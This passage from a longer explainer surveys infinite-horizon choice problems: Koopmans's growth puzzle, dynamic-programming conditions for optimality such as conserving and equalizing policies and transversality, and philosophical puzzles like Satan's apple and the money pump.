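If capital instead had a constant return of 10%, the society with γ = 2 and 3% population growth would have a best path, even with no discounting and equal weight for every person. Consumption per person would grow by 5% a year. With γ = 2, each person's shortfall from the utility ceiling would then shrink by about 5% a year, faster than the population grows, so the sum of everyone's shortfalls would be finite. Diminishing returns therefore help to cause the puzzle in this society, although they resolve it when generations count equally.

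### What to give up

Koopmans thought the result should change how people choose ethical principles. In a paper in *Study week on the econometric approach to development planning*, the proceedings of a Vatican conference, he argued that one may want to see what a principle leads to before adopting it. Shiell quotes a later paper in which Koopmans wrote that ethical principles "need mathematical screening" to determine whether anyone can carry them out in given circumstances. Giving all people equal weight fails that screening if the population grows forever.

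In his Nobel lecture, Koopmans supports this approach with a case in which discounting looks much worse. A population of constant size lives on a resource that it can't replace or recycle, and everyone dies when the resource runs out. Without discounting, everyone alive before then gets the same amount. With discounting, earlier people get more, the last ones are no better off than before, and the resource runs out sooner, so some people who would have had a share get none. Koopmans used the contrast to argue that nobody can settle the discount rate fairly without knowing what opportunities people at different times will have.

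Koopmans and the econometrician Franklin Fisher disagreed about the paper's lesson when they discussed it at the Vatican. Fisher preferred to think that something was wrong with the model. Economists had adopted infinite horizons largely for convenience, and he would rather give those up than an ethical principle. Koopmans replied that finite horizons cause similar, though milder, problems. Shiell's finite-horizon paths support his view. An end date guarantees that a best path exists, but for the thousand-year society that path begins in near-starvation and ends in a splurge.

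Fisher had a point, though, because a principle can be useful even when there is no best path. Counting everyone equally fails only when the planner has to find one. The planner can still rank the golden rule above a path on which nobody eats, and a path with one splurge a century from now above both.

The assumption about population is also open to doubt. Growth of 3% a year would multiply the population by roughly ten trillion in a thousand years. Koopmans traced the difficulty to indefinite population growth, since Ramsey had found a fair solution for a population of constant size. He also acknowledged that the model leaves out limits on resources, because it assumes that doubling both labour and capital always doubles output.

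Shiell keeps the infinite horizon and the equal weights but excludes every path on which consumption per person ever falls. Consumption falls when a splurge ends, so the rule excludes all splurges and removes the reason to save for one. Among the remaining paths, one that reaches the golden rule overtakes any that levels off below it, because a growing population multiplies even a small permanent difference until it outweighs any earlier loss. The best path rises steadily to the golden rule and stays there.

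Early generations still have to save for later, richer ones, and Arrow, among others, worried that they would have to save too much in undiscounted models. Shiell responds by adding a parameter for aversion to inequality, which raises consumption at the start and delays the economy's arrival at the golden rule. At the parameter's extreme, a society with 25 units of capital per person keeps its capital at that level, and everyone consumes 2.25 forever.

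Shiell also builds the rule into the planner's objective by treating utility above the golden-rule level as a loss, just like utility below it. The justification is a contract between generations, in which early generations save so that later ones can live at the golden rule, and later ones agree to take no more than that.

Shiell's objective violates the Pareto principle, which holds that a change is an improvement if it makes everyone better off. Shiell gives an example in which consumption alternates between one unit below the golden rule and one unit above it, which with the numbers used here is 2, 4, 2, 4 and so on. Suppose the society wastes part of its output, so that people get 1.99, 3, 1.99, 3 instead. Everyone is worse off, but Shiell's objective ranks the second path higher because it deviates less from 3 overall. Shiell accepts this as a consequence of the contract and is more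 troubled that the ethical target depends on technology, since a change in what the economy can produce would change how much people may rightly consume.

The loss is clearer for a society that inherits more capital than the golden rule requires. With 225 units per person, it could consume the surplus of 125 at once and then 3 a year forever. Shiell's rule requires it to consume only 3 a year from the start, even though consuming the surplus would leave no later generation with less than 3.

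## Why choosing the best step each time can yield nothing

Koopmans's growing economy has no best path when people count equally. But even where a best plan exists, an agent can lose everything by choosing the best step each time. Dynamic programming, the standard method for sequences of decisions, shows where this way of choosing goes wrong.

### The value of a state

A state is everything about the present situation that affects what the agent can still get, such as the amount of cake left. The value of a state is the supremum of the payoffs that the agent's plans can achieve from that state. An agent that knows the value of every state needs to look only one step ahead, because the value of the next state already reflects everything that could follow.

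The Bellman equation, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman, connects these values:

V(s) = the largest available r + βV(s′).

Here s is the current state, r is the reward for a step and s′ is the state that step leads to. If chance affects the next state, V(s′) is an average over the possible next states. The equation suggests taking a step that keeps the value, so that r + βV(s′) equals V(s). After such a step the agent can still get as much as before.

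Suppose an agent that doesn't discount starts in state 1. In state n it can stop and receive 1 − 1/n, or receive nothing and go on to state n + 1. This is the bounded button with slightly different payoffs: 0, 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on. If state 4 is the last, the agent must stop there, so state 4 is worth 3/4. In state 3 the agent can stop for 2/3 or go on to a state worth 3/4, so state 3 is also worth 3/4. By the same reasoning, so are states 2 and 1. Following the rule, the agent goes on three times, stops, and receives 3/4, the most it could get.

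Without a last state, every state is worth 1, because from any of them the agent can reach a payoff as close to 1 as it likes. Stopping in state n loses 1/n of that value, while going on loses nothing because the next state is also worth 1. An agent that follows the rule therefore goes on in every state, so it never stops and receives 0.

These values are all correct, and they satisfy the Bellman equation in every state, since 1 is the larger of 1 − 1/n and 1. But the equation would also hold if every state were worth 5, because it only ties each value to the next, and there is no last state whose payoff would fix all the earlier values.

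As in the button example, the agent could instead predict its own later choices, but there would still be no policy it had reason to follow in every state. Policy iteration, a standard method that alternates between evaluating a policy and improving it, would switch endlessly between continuing in every state and stopping in every state.

### Value lost and value never collected

Lester Dubins and Leonard Savage supplied the missing condition in a 1965 book on gambling. They called a policy thrifty (later writers also say conserving) if every step keeps the best value still available. A policy is equalizing if the value still to be collected shrinks to zero as time passes. Hordijk (1975) states in *Convergent Dynamic Programming* that a policy is optimal if and only if it is both conserving and equalizing. This theorem assumes that the absolute values of a policy's rewards have a finite sum,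 so it doesn't cover the unbounded button, where every state has infinite value.

A little bookkeeping shows why the theorem is true. At any date, add what the agent has already collected to the value of its current state. The sum is what it could end up with if it chose perfectly from then on. It starts at the value of the first state, and it falls only when a step loses value. In the long run, what the agent has collected approaches what its policy pays. So

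value at the start = received + lost through bad steps + never collected.

Neither kind of loss can be negative, so the agent receives the full value only if both are zero. A policy is conserving if it loses nothing to bad steps, and equalizing if it leaves no value uncollected. The lecture notes *Thirfty and equalizing policies* (2023) describe the first property as making no "immediate, irremediable mistakes". Waiting is never such a mistake in the stopping problem, because the agent can always remedy it by stopping later.

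| Policy, starting in state 1 | Lost through bad steps | Never collected | Received |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop in state 2 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Stop in state 10 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Stop in state 1,000 | 0.001 | 0 | 0.999 |
| Never stop | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Endless deferral is conserving because no step reduces the reward the agent could still get, but it is not equalizing because the agent never collects that reward. No other policy in this problem is conserving, since stopping always yields less than the agent could have got by waiting longer. An optimal policy must have both properties, so this problem has none.

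Tolerating small losses may not help. In another of Hordijk's examples, the prize for stopping grows with each wait, but the process may break down before the agent collects. Stopping at any stage gives up at least 2 units of value. An agent that accepts any step costing up to 1 unit still never stops, and it receives nothing. (In the table's problem, the same tolerance would allow the agent to stop but wouldn't make it do so.)

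Hordijk also proves that a best policy exists if there are finitely many states and finitely many actions in each. This doesn't cover the stopping problem, which has infinitely many states. Having infinitely many actions can also leave no best policy. In a three-state example, an agent in state 1 chooses its chance a of moving to a state with a prize of 1 each period, and its chance b of moving to a state with a prize of 2. Either prize ends the process, and b can't exceed the square root of a. With a = 0.01 and b = 0.1, the agent waits about nine periods on average and its expected prize is 1.91. With a = 0.0001 and b = 0.01, it waits about 99 periods for an expected 1.99. Smaller chances always allow a better mix of prizes, and without discounting the longer wait doesn't reduce the prize's value, but an agent that sets both chances to zero never leaves state 1.

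### A cake on the borderline

These examples have no best policy. A cake-eating problem with linear utility and βR = 1 does have one, but an agent that only checks each step can still miss it.

Brinkhuis (2014) analyses this case in *On the uniform limit condition for discrete-time infinite horizon problems*. Suppose the cake has 100 units and grows by 5% a year, and β is 1/1.05. Eating it all now yields 100 units of utility. Eating it all next year yields 105, which are worth 100 today. Eating it all in any later year is also worth 100 today, as is spreading it over several years, provided the agent eventually eats it all. No plan is worth more than 100 today, so eating it all now is optimal.

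Waiting a year is never a mistake. A cake of size x is worth x, and leaving it for a year produces a cake of size 1.05x, which is worth x once discounted. The policy of always saving therefore satisfies the Bellman equation at every date, yet it yields nothing. A cake of size 100 still has a discounted value of 100 after a thousand years of saving. An agent that eats half the cake today and saves the rest forever also makes no bad step, and it receives 50.

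The agent here is indifferent between eating and waiting at every date, so a tie-breaking rule in favor of eating is enough to keep it from waiting forever. That rule would change nothing in the stopping problem, because the value of stopping is always slightly below the value of going on. The borderline cake problem has a best plan, but there is none if βR is even slightly above 1. Linear utility also matters, because with γ = 0.5 and βR^(1−γ) exactly 1, spreading the cake over more dates always helps and no plan is best.

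Brinkhuis used the borderline cake to correct a claim in Daron Acemoglu's textbook *Introduction to Modern Economic Growth* (2009). Acemoglu stated that a plan is optimal if it satisfies the Bellman equation at every date, provided that the discounted rewards of each plan have a finite sum. The borderline cake meets this condition, since no plan yields more than 100, but for any date, however distant, some plan collects its entire 100 after it. Brinkhuis proposes a stronger requirement, the uniform limit condition. For any amount, however small, there must be a single date after which no plan has more than that amount left to collect. Under this condition every policy is equalizing, so checking each step is enough.

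### The transversality condition

Economists often test a plan differently, with an Euler equation and a transversality condition. Kamihigashi (2006), in *Transversality Conditions and Dynamic Economic Behavior*, explains the difference between the two using the shortest path from a point to an infinitely long straight line. The path must be straight, because any detour would make it longer. But infinitely many straight paths reach the line, some very long, so the shortest path must also meet the line at a right angle.

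The Euler equation corresponds to straightness. It requires that the agent can't gain by leaving its plan for a while and then returning to it, as in the argument about moving a crumb between two meals. The transversality condition corresponds to the right angle. It requires that the agent can't gain by leaving the plan permanently.

In a problem with a last period, the transversality condition requires leaving nothing at the end, unless consuming the remainder would have added no benefit. In an infinite problem, the discounted value of what is left must go to zero, where value is the stock multiplied by what one more unit of it is worth. A plan that saves too much for ever violates this condition. Kamihigashi warns against confusing the transversality condition with the "no-Ponzi-game" condition, which economists also impose to stop a borrower from letting debt grow for ever.

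The cake-eater with logarithmic utility, β = 0.97 and R = 1.05 does best by eating 3% of the cake each year, and its meals then grow by about 1.9% a year. Suppose it instead starts with a first meal half as large and lets its meals grow at the same rate. Moving a crumb between any two meals still brings no gain, so the plan satisfies the Euler equation. But these meals use up only half the original cake. The other half goes uneaten and grows at 5% a year forever. Its discounted value never shrinks, so the plan fails the transversality condition.

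Karatzas and Sudderth (2010), in *Two Characterizations of Optimality in Dynamic Programming*, study how the Euler equation and transversality condition relate to the conserving and equalizing tests. For the borderline cake, the two pairs match. One more unit of cake is always worth 1, so the value of what is left is its discounted size, and endless saving fails both the transversality condition and the equalizing test. The half-sized meals show that the tests don't always match one to one. Logarithmic utility rises so slowly that the discounted total value of the remaining cake goes to zero, so the plan is equalizing. It isn't conserving, however, because a first meal of 1.5% already loses value. The Euler equation doesn't detect this loss because it compares only neighbouring meals, while the Bellman equation compares each meal with everything that could follow.

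### When discounting is enough

Discounting solves the problem if the reward in each period is also limited. Suppose the limit is 1 and β is 0.9. All rewards together are then worth at most 10 today, those after the first 50 periods at most about 0.05, and those after the first 100 less than 0.0003. Whatever the agent does, the discounted value still to be collected shrinks to zero, so every policy is equalizing. The agent then only has to avoid steps that lose value, and it always can if each state has finitely many actions.

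The stopping problem then has a best state to stop in, as the discounted button did. With β = 0.9 it is state 4, where stopping yields 0.75 and continuing is worth only 0.72. The Bellman equation now includes a loss from waiting.

Discounting also removes the false solutions. Feinberg notes in *Total Reward Criteria* that bounded rewards and a discount factor below 1 make the Bellman equation contracting. With a discount factor of 0.9, if two sets of guessed values differ by at most 1, the values calculated from them differ by at most 0.9 one step back, 0.81 two steps back, and so on. Only one bounded set of values can therefore satisfy the equation. A value of 5 in every state no longer works, because continuing would be worth 4.5.

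The word "bounded" matters, as another example from Brinkhuis shows. A consumer can eat at most 1 unit per period but can borrow without limit. With β = 0.9, eating 1 unit every period is worth 10, whatever the consumer's wealth. But the Bellman equation has a second solution, in which wealth x has value x. A consumer who relied on that solution would be indifferent between eating and saving at every date, and might never eat. So an agent can defer for ever even in a discounted problem with bounded rewards, if its values are wrong but still satisfy the equation.

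If rewards can grow without limit, there may be no optimal stopping rule even with discounting. In *A Counterexample in Discounted Dynamic Programming* (Hordijk and Tijms, 1971), the payoff for stopping in state n is (1 − 1/n)/β^n, where β is the discount factor. With β = 0.9, stopping in state 10 pays about 2.6 and in state 50 about 190. Discounting over n periods cancels this growth and leaves 1 − 1/n, as in the original problem, so no stopping rule is optimal.

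A growing cake puts no limit on the size of a meal, but the impatience condition can still bound the total value of future meals. With γ below 1, no meal at date t can be worth more than saving the whole cake and eating it all at that date. When βR^(1−γ) is below 1, the discounted values of these largest possible meals form a shrinking series with a finite sum. Brinkhuis shows that the uniform limit condition then holds, so there is a date after which no plan yields much more value.

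### Patience without a discount factor

Even with finitely many states and actions, an agent may have no best plan if it evaluates its rewards in an unusual way. Flesch, Predtetchinski and colleagues (2026) prove this in *Optimal strategies in Markov decision processes with finitely additive evaluations*, using a three-state problem that involves no chance.

Discounting can be seen as dividing a total weight of 1 among all dates. With β = 0.9, the first date gets 0.1, the second 0.09 and the third 0.081. As β approaches 1, the weight spreads more thinly over more dates. At the extreme, each date would have weight zero while all dates together still had weight 1. An ordinary probability distribution can't work like this, because infinitely many zeros add up to zero, but a finitely additive measure can, because it only requires weights to add up across finitely many separate sets of dates.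 It might give weight 1/2 to the set of odd dates and 1/1,000 to the set containing every thousandth date, matching how often they occur. An agent that uses this measure cares only about its long-run average reward. It is completely patient in that nothing in the first million periods affects its evaluation.

Patience of this kind doesn't by itself rule out a best plan. Flesch and colleagues build on a 2023 theorem by Abraham Neyman that requires one further property, the time value of money principle. Under this principle, the agent must consider one stream of rewards at least as good as another if its running total is at least as high at every date, so being paid the same amount sooner can't be worse. When the principle holds, every problem with finitely many states and actions has a single strategy that is optimal for every such patient evaluation and for all discount factors close enough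 to 1.

The 2026 counterexample drops the principle. At every odd stage the agent chooses whether to receive 1 unit now or 1 unit at the next stage, and gets nothing at the other stage. Half of the agent's evaluation is the share of odd stages at which it receives the unit. The other half comes from a measure that gives full weight to each set of multiples of 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, however rare those multiples become.

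To do well on the first half, the agent should almost always take the unit now. To do well on the second, it needs to wait only occasionally. Its payoff is 3/4 if it waits just before every fourth stage, and about 0.999 if it waits just before every 1,024th. Waiting less often always brings the payoff closer to 1, but if the agent never waits, it loses the whole second half and gets 1/2. No strategy reaches 1. Choosing at random doesn't help, because the expected rewards at the two stages of each pair still add up to 1.

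This evaluation goes beyond patience, since a unit paid at every 1,024th stage is worth 1/2 to the agent, but the same unit paid one stage earlier each time is worth only about 0.001. Flesch and colleagues describe the measure as "delicately constructed", and few agents are likely to have such preferences. The example also lacks the ruin of endless deferral, because the agent does no worse than 1/2 by always taking the unit now. But it does make stepwise comparison useless, because any single choice has weight zero and so can't be a mistake, just as no single answer mattered to Fred.

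A much simpler mixture brings endless deferral back. In another example from the paper, the agent receives 1 unit per period until it switches, nothing in the period when it switches, and 1.5 units in every later period. Its evaluation gives equal weight to the discounted reward, with β = 0.5, and the long-run average reward. Switching at once is worth 1.125. Switching at the fifth stage is worth about 1.242, because the sacrifice comes later and the long-run average is the same. Each further delay adds a little, and the value approaches 1.25. But never switching is worth only 1, less than switching at the start.

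## Satan's apple: good steps that add up to a bad result

An agent that waits forever never takes a step that loses value, yet ends up with nothing. Arntzenius and colleagues describe this pattern in two stories, "Trumped" and "Satan's apple". Trumped is endless deferral with a penalty for each wait. Satan's apple has nearly the same payoffs, but differs from deferral in a way that changes what a rational agent should do.

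### A deal that God always renews

Donald Trump has just arrived in Purgatory, where he will stay forever unless he accepts a deal from God. If he spends tomorrow in Hell, he may spend the next two days in Heaven before returning to Purgatory for good. Heaven is as pleasant as Hell is unpleasant, so he accepts. The next evening God offers him two more days in Heaven, on top of the two God already owes him, for one more day in Hell. He accepts again. God renews the offer every evening and Trump always accepts, so he spends eternity in Hell.

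If a day in Heaven counts as 1, a day in Hell as −1 and a day in Purgatory as 0, then Trump gets a total of n by accepting n deals and then refusing, since he spends n days in Hell and 2n in Heaven. Pressing the unbounded button at date n also yields n. But never pressing it yields zero, whereas Trump suffers forever if he never refuses God's deals.

Arntzenius and colleagues think Trump goes wrong by ignoring the offers he will accept later. His days in Heaven always come after his last day in Hell, so accepting a deal benefits him only if he eventually refuses a later one. What he should have done depends on details missing from the story, such as whether God would return with a new offer after a refusal. They therefore turn to a harder case, in which the agent takes her other choices into account.

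### The apple

Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and lets Eve take whichever ones she likes. She can take any finite number without penalty, but if she takes infinitely many, she is expelled from the Garden of Eden for greed. Either way, she eats what she took. Above all she wants to stay in the Garden, and after that to eat as much apple as possible.

Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, assigns numbers to the story. The first piece is half the apple, the second a quarter, the third an eighth, and so on. Eating a piece adds utility equal to its fraction of the apple, and expulsion lowers utility by 10. Satan offers the first piece after a minute, the second 30 seconds later, the third 15 seconds after that, and so on, so he has made every offer by the end of the second minute.

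With these numbers, the apple closely matches the bounded button. Taking only the first n pieces yields 1 − (1/2)^n, the same as pressing the button at date n, so each piece taken corresponds to one more wait. Taking every piece, which corresponds to never pressing, yields 1 − 10 = −9. The supremum is 1 in both problems, and no plan attains it.

Pressing the button ends the problem, but if Eve refuses piece 5, Satan still offers her piece 6. This difference is important because it lets her compare taking piece 5 with leaving it while holding all her other choices fixed, and taking it always comes out ahead. That comparison is impossible with the button, because an agent that presses it has no later choices to hold fixed. Kowalczyk (2020), in *Persons, Populations, and Value*, discusses a version of the apple in which one refusal ends the offers, which makes it the button problem with a worse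 payoff for never stopping. Taking a piece no longer dominates refusing it, because if Eve would go on to take every piece, she does better to refuse the first and get 0 instead of −9.

Eve also eats as she goes, whereas an agent that defers forever consumes nothing. She is punished only if the infinite series of offers comes to an end. If Satan offered one piece a day, Eve would never have taken infinitely many, and she could go on eating in the Garden forever. Rubio (2017), in *God Meets Satan's Apple*, calls this a "pseudo-solution" because it fails in a companion puzzle from *Satan, Saint Peter and Saint Petersburg* (Bartha, Barker and Hájek, 2014). St Peter lets a new arrival choose how many days to spend in Heaven by making one tick for each day in an infinitely long notebook. New arrivals must make the ticks in Hell, so anyone who keeps adding them never leaves. St Peter's offer is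 closer to endless deferral than the apple is, because the bad outcome is never stopping.

### Satan's argument

Satan urges Eve to consider the pieces one at a time. His argument has six steps:

1. Leaving piece 1 aside, Eve will take either finitely many pieces or infinitely many.
2. If she takes finitely many others, adding piece 1 gives her more apple and no penalty.
3. If she takes infinitely many others, she will be expelled whatever she does about piece 1, and taking it gives her more apple on the way out.
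4. So taking piece 1 dominates leaving it.
5. If taking a piece dominates leaving it, rationality requires Eve to take it.
6. The same reasoning applies to every other piece, so rationality requires her to take them all.

The first four steps are correct. Step 5 is the weak point, and whether it holds depends on how Eve makes her choices.

### Choosing all the pieces at once

Suppose Eve must give Satan a complete list of the pieces she wants. Arntzenius and colleagues argue that step 5 is then false. Taking nothing is better than taking everything, so rationality can't require her to take everything. So rationality doesn't always require choosing the dominant option for each part of a decision.

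Step 5 seems right because it holds whenever there are finitely many options. In their example, you are choosing an outfit for a party, and your green pants go better than your other pants with any combination of shirt and shoes. If you own three pairs of pants, four shirts and two pairs of shoes, you have 24 possible outfits, and at least one must be the best. Any best outfit has to include the green pants, since otherwise you could improve it by swapping them in, so you should wear the green pants.

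The proof relies on there being a best outfit, but Eve has no best list. She can improve any finite list by adding a piece, and any infinite list is worse than an empty one. So the fact that a piece would improve every list doesn't show that it belongs to a best list.

### Choosing one piece at a time

Arntzenius and colleagues write that deciding on the offers one at a time instead of all together can be "the difference between riches and ruin". In the one-at-a-time case, whether Eve should accept an offer depends on how that choice affects her later ones.

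She is safe if she can bind herself at the start to taking, say, the first million pieces and no others. There is no best commitment, since allowing one more piece would always be slightly better, but many commitments would keep her in the Garden with almost the whole apple.

Even if she can't bind herself, her present choice may influence what she does later. Suppose she is confident that taking piece 1 would cause her to take all the rest, and that refusing it would cause her to refuse all the rest. Then she should refuse it, because she would rather have no apple in the Garden than a whole apple outside. Satan compared taking and refusing while holding her other choices fixed, but here those choices depend on whether she takes piece 1.

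Finally, suppose Eve is certain at every piece that her choice won't influence any later choice. She can then treat her other choices as fixed, so she should take each piece when she comes to it. Arntzenius and colleagues conclude that rationality requires her to take them all, even though this gets her expelled. Resolving to stop after a million pieces doesn't help if she can change her mind, because taking piece 1,000,001 will be better than leaving it.

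They recognize that this is hard to accept, and support it by replacing Eve with an infinite line of advisors. Each sits in a separate cubicle and decides about one piece, at the same moment as all the others, caring only about Eve's interests. Advisor 37 knows that his decision can't affect the others. If they approve finitely many pieces, approving his gives Eve more apple, and if they approve infinitely many, refusing his won't save her. So he approves it, as do all the others, and Eve is expelled even though every advisor gave the best advice he could.

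Evidential decision theory can give advisor 37 a reason to refuse his piece. It rates an act by how good the news of it would be, while causal decision theory, which Arntzenius and colleagues accept, rates an act only by what it brings about. If advisor 37 thinks the other advisors reason as he does, his own refusal is evidence that they will refuse too. Even weak evidence could be enough on Meacham's numbers, since piece 37 is worth about seven trillionths of a unit and expulsion loses Eve 10 units. Refusing is worthwhile if it lowers his probability that Eve will be expelled by even one trillionth. Meacham rules this out by stipulating that Eve regards her choices as both causally and evidentially independent. Under that assumption the two theories agree, and she takes every piece.

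The same arithmetic applies to causal influence. If Eve thinks that refusing piece 37 would make her even one trillionth less likely to end up taking infinitely many, she should refuse it. The argument for taking every piece therefore works only if she is certain that she has no such influence, and few people could be that certain about their own future behaviour.

The argument also doesn't apply to deferral, because pressing the button always influences later choices by removing them. Even if Arntzenius and colleagues are right about Eve, they haven't shown that a rational agent must defer forever.

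### Predicting one's own choices

If a refusal ends the offers, a rational agent's choice depends on how it expects to choose later. Bartha and colleagues examine this case with an Eve who assigns probabilities to her own future choices.

Suppose she first thinks there is a 1% chance that she will take every piece. She spreads the other 99% over stopping after one piece, two pieces, three and so on, with each number half as likely as the one before. Every piece she takes rules out some of the ways she might have stopped, so the chance that she will never stop goes up. It rises to about 2% when she takes the second piece, about 3.9% when she takes the third, and about 84% when she takes the tenth.

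This Eve takes two pieces and refuses the third. The remaining pieces together are worth only 0.25, while a 3.9% chance of falling from 0.75 to −9 lowers her expected value by about 0.38. Any initial chance of taking everything, however small, will eventually lead her to refuse a piece, because the value of the remaining pieces shrinks toward zero while the probability that she never stops approaches one.

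But if Eve can work this out in advance, she knows she will stop, and her 1% was a mistake. Once she corrects it to zero, the third piece looks safe, and so does every piece after it. Bartha and colleagues therefore consider a method of deliberation in which an agent keeps adjusting the probabilities it assigns to its own acts. Eve assigns a probability to taking each piece if she gets that far. She raises it if taking looks better than refusing, lowers it if refusing looks better, and repeats this until the probabilities stop changing.

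They prove that she can settle only when every one of these probabilities is 0 or 1. Suppose some lie in between. If her doubts about the later pieces are large enough that she is sure she will stop somewhere, taking the current piece looks safe, and the probability that she takes it rises. If her doubts are so small that she might never stop, then far enough along the sequence she is nearly sure that she won't. Refusing looks better there, so the probabilities that she takes those pieces fall.

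The certainties stay fixed only because the rule changes a probability in proportion to both its current size and its distance from 1, so it can never move a 0 or a 1. An Eve who is certain she will take every piece stays certain, even though refusing would look better to her at every step.

One of these settled states does keep her in the Garden. Suppose Eve is sure that she will take ten pieces and refuse the eleventh, and also sure that if she took the eleventh she would never stop. She then has good reason to take the first ten and refuse the next, and she ends up with about 0.999 of the apple. A drinker who never has a second glass, for fear of finishing the bottle, relies on a similar belief. But this works only if Eve expects her later self to behave badly. If she did take the eleventh piece, she would have good reason to stop soon afterwards, and once she realizes this she has no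 reason to refuse the eleventh.

### When a commitment is slightly weak

In the original story, binding saves Eve only if it is almost perfect, a point Arntzenius and colleagues credit to the philosopher Jamie Dreier. Suppose Eve commits to refusing all further pieces, but at each offer there is an independent one-in-ten-million chance that she takes the piece anyway. She has a 63% chance of lapsing at least once in ten million offers, and a 99.995% chance in a hundred million. Because the offers never run out, she is sure to lapse eventually, and the same is true after each lapse. With probability 1, she therefore takes infinitely many pieces and loses the Garden.

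Her resolve can be imperfect if it strengthens quickly enough. If the chance of a lapse halved with every offer, the chances would have a finite sum, and with probability 1 she would lapse only finitely many times. But if the chance stayed constant, however small, she would lapse infinitely many times and be ruined.

The same kind of unreliability helps at the button. Suppose an agent always decides to wait, but its finger slips onto the button once in ten million dates on average. It is sure to press eventually, and its expected payoff is almost the full 1 unit at the bounded button and ten million units at the unbounded one. A single slip ends deferral, whereas Eve needs to refuse almost every piece for the rest of the sequence. Anyone who uses Satan's apple as a model of deferral will therefore get the effect of small random errors backwards.

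### Unlucky or irrational

Arntzenius and colleagues hold that rational agents in situations like Eve's are punished "not for their irrationality, but for their inability to self bind". Ulysses had himself tied to the mast because he expected the Sirens to distort his values, but Eve would benefit from binding herself even though her values never change and she never reasons badly.

Meacham turns this defence into a general rule, the Binding Principle. Under this rule, if a decision theory has a counterintuitive result only for agents who can't bind themselves, the result doesn't count against the theory. Meacham rejects the rule because an Eve who can bind herself has more options and so faces a different problem. That she would do well in that problem doesn't make the theory's advice any better for an Eve who can't bind herself.

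Meacham compares this with a puzzle called Death in Damascus. A man must go to Damascus or Aleppo, and Death, an excellent predictor, is waiting in whichever city he expects the man to choose. As soon as the man leans towards one city, he has reason to prefer the other. If he could toss a coin that Death couldn't predict, he would have a 50% chance of surviving. But a man without such a coin still needs advice, and telling him how well he would do with one doesn't help.

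In a longer version, which Meacham takes from Reed Richter, the man starts halfway between the cities. Each is an hour away, and he has five hours until nightfall, when jackals will eat him if he is still outside. He sets off for one city, becomes more confident that Death is there, turns round, and keeps turning round until he has only an hour left. Causal decision theory approves of every step, even though he could have predicted at the start that he would waste four hours. An agent who could bind himself would walk straight to one of the cities. The Binding Principle implies that the wasted hours do not count against the theory, and Meacham finds this implausible.

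Meacham shows that some decision rules can do better without binding, which undermines the appeal to inability as an excuse. Cohesive decision theory, for example, tells an agent to follow the complete strategy that looked best from its initial standpoint. In effect, the agent acts as it would have bound itself to act. An Eve who follows such a rule can take 100 pieces and then stop, even though nothing holds her to the plan.

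Cohesive decision theory has problems of its own. Under it, an alcoholic should go to the bar and not drink, since that is the best strategy, even if she expects to give in once she is there. The theory also doesn't require Eve to stop taking pieces. She has no best strategy, so Meacham's rule permits any strategy whose value is close enough to the supremum. Suppose "close enough" means within a thousandth of a unit, so that she may take the first ten pieces and then stop. She may then also stop after eleven, or after any larger finite number. After each piece from the tenth on, she may either stop or continue, and if she always continues, she takes everything without making a choice the rule forbids. Meacham acknowledges that the rule only makes stopping permissible. Theories by Michael Bratman, David Gauthier and Edward McClennen go further and require an agent, under certain conditions,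 to carry out a plan it has already made.

Meacham has the stronger argument, largely because Eve is "unable" to stop only in the sense that her decision theory rules it out. Nothing else prevents her from refusing piece 101, and she could follow a plan to stop at 100 if she were willing to go against the theory. Meacham notes that willpower wouldn't help an agent who always follows standard decision theory, because the theory would require her to abandon the plan. The advisors in their cubicles really are unable to coordinate, so it seems fair to call them unlucky, but Eve is one person who can remember her plan.

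### Judging the whole sequence

Another response is that each of Eve's choices is rational but the sequence as a whole is irrational. Arntzenius and colleagues reject norms on whole sequences because such norms can't motivate anyone. People face particular decisions at particular times, and if Eve decides correctly every time, there is no further moment at which she could follow the norm by doing something else.

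Another version of the objection starts from the premise that someone ought to do something only if she can decide to do it. If Eve can't bind herself, then at piece 37 she can decide only about piece 37. The whole sequence is never one of her options, so we can't say she ought to have chosen a different one. On this view, her successive selves are like the two players in a prisoner's dilemma. Each player does what is best for himself, and both end up worse off than if they had cooperated, but most people wouldn't call the pair irrational.

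Others think that people are answerable for what they do over time. The philosopher Chrisoula Andreou discusses Tenenbaum's view that someone can be irrational over a period without being irrational at any moment in it. In *A Reply to the Synchronist*, Podgorski observes that people ordinarily criticize each other for how they form, reconsider and revise their intentions, as well as for the intentions they have at a given moment.

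Rubio proposes a norm that sounds too weak to dispute. It forbids choosing an option that is worse than every other available option. If Eve must take the pieces in order and chooses only how many to take, the norm forbids taking them all. If she may skip pieces, the norm allows taking them all, because taking every second piece would be worse. She would still be expelled, and she would get less apple.

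Even where the norm applies, Eve can't use it to decide when to stop. After any finite number of pieces she has not yet violated it, and she can still comply by stopping later. A norm for whole sequences can therefore rule out endless deferral without identifying any particular wait as the mistake. It is useful to an agent that is still choosing a plan and can stick to it, but gives little help to one that decides afresh each time.

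### Discontinuity at infinity

Bartha and colleagues call the structure behind these puzzles "discontinuity at infinity". An agent has a sequence of options, each better than the last, that approaches a further option, the limit. The values of the options in the sequence also approach a number, but the limit option is worth far less than that number. For Eve, taking the first n pieces approaches taking every piece as n grows. The values of those plans approach 1, but taking every piece is worth −9. With the bounded button, the values approach 1 and the limit option is worth 0.

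A story about roubles, also from Arntzenius and colleagues, shows how abrupt the change can be. At noon a bank offers a man ten numbered roubles if he burns the lowest-numbered one he has. It repeats the offer at 12:30, 12:45 and so on, making infinitely many offers before one o'clock. Each time he accepts, his pile grows by nine roubles. At one o'clock he has nothing, because he burned rouble 1 at the first offer, rouble 2 at the second, and so on through every rouble he received.

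Rubio reports a principle from Bartha and colleagues that leads agents into these traps even where dominance does not. It forbids an act if another available act is part of a better plan than any plan that includes the first. This intuitive-sounding principle forbids pressing the button at any date, because waiting is always part of a better plan, which is to press one date later.

This structure may undermine a well-known argument about preferences. Suppose someone prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. A trader can charge them a little for each swap until they end up with the item they started with and less money. Philosophers often use this "money pump" to argue that such preferences are irrational.

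A trader could also turn Eve into a money pump. Suppose she holds every piece and is about to be expelled. She would pay to exchange them all for piece 1, then gladly exchange piece 1 for pieces 1 and 2, those for the first three, and so on. If the exchanges speed up so that infinitely many fit into an hour, she ends up holding every piece again, minus her payment. Yet it doesn't seem irrational to want to stay in the Garden and to want more apple. Bartha and colleagues conclude that unless some solution protects agents like Eve, money pump arguments are invalid, because someone can be vulnerable to a money pump without having defective preferences.

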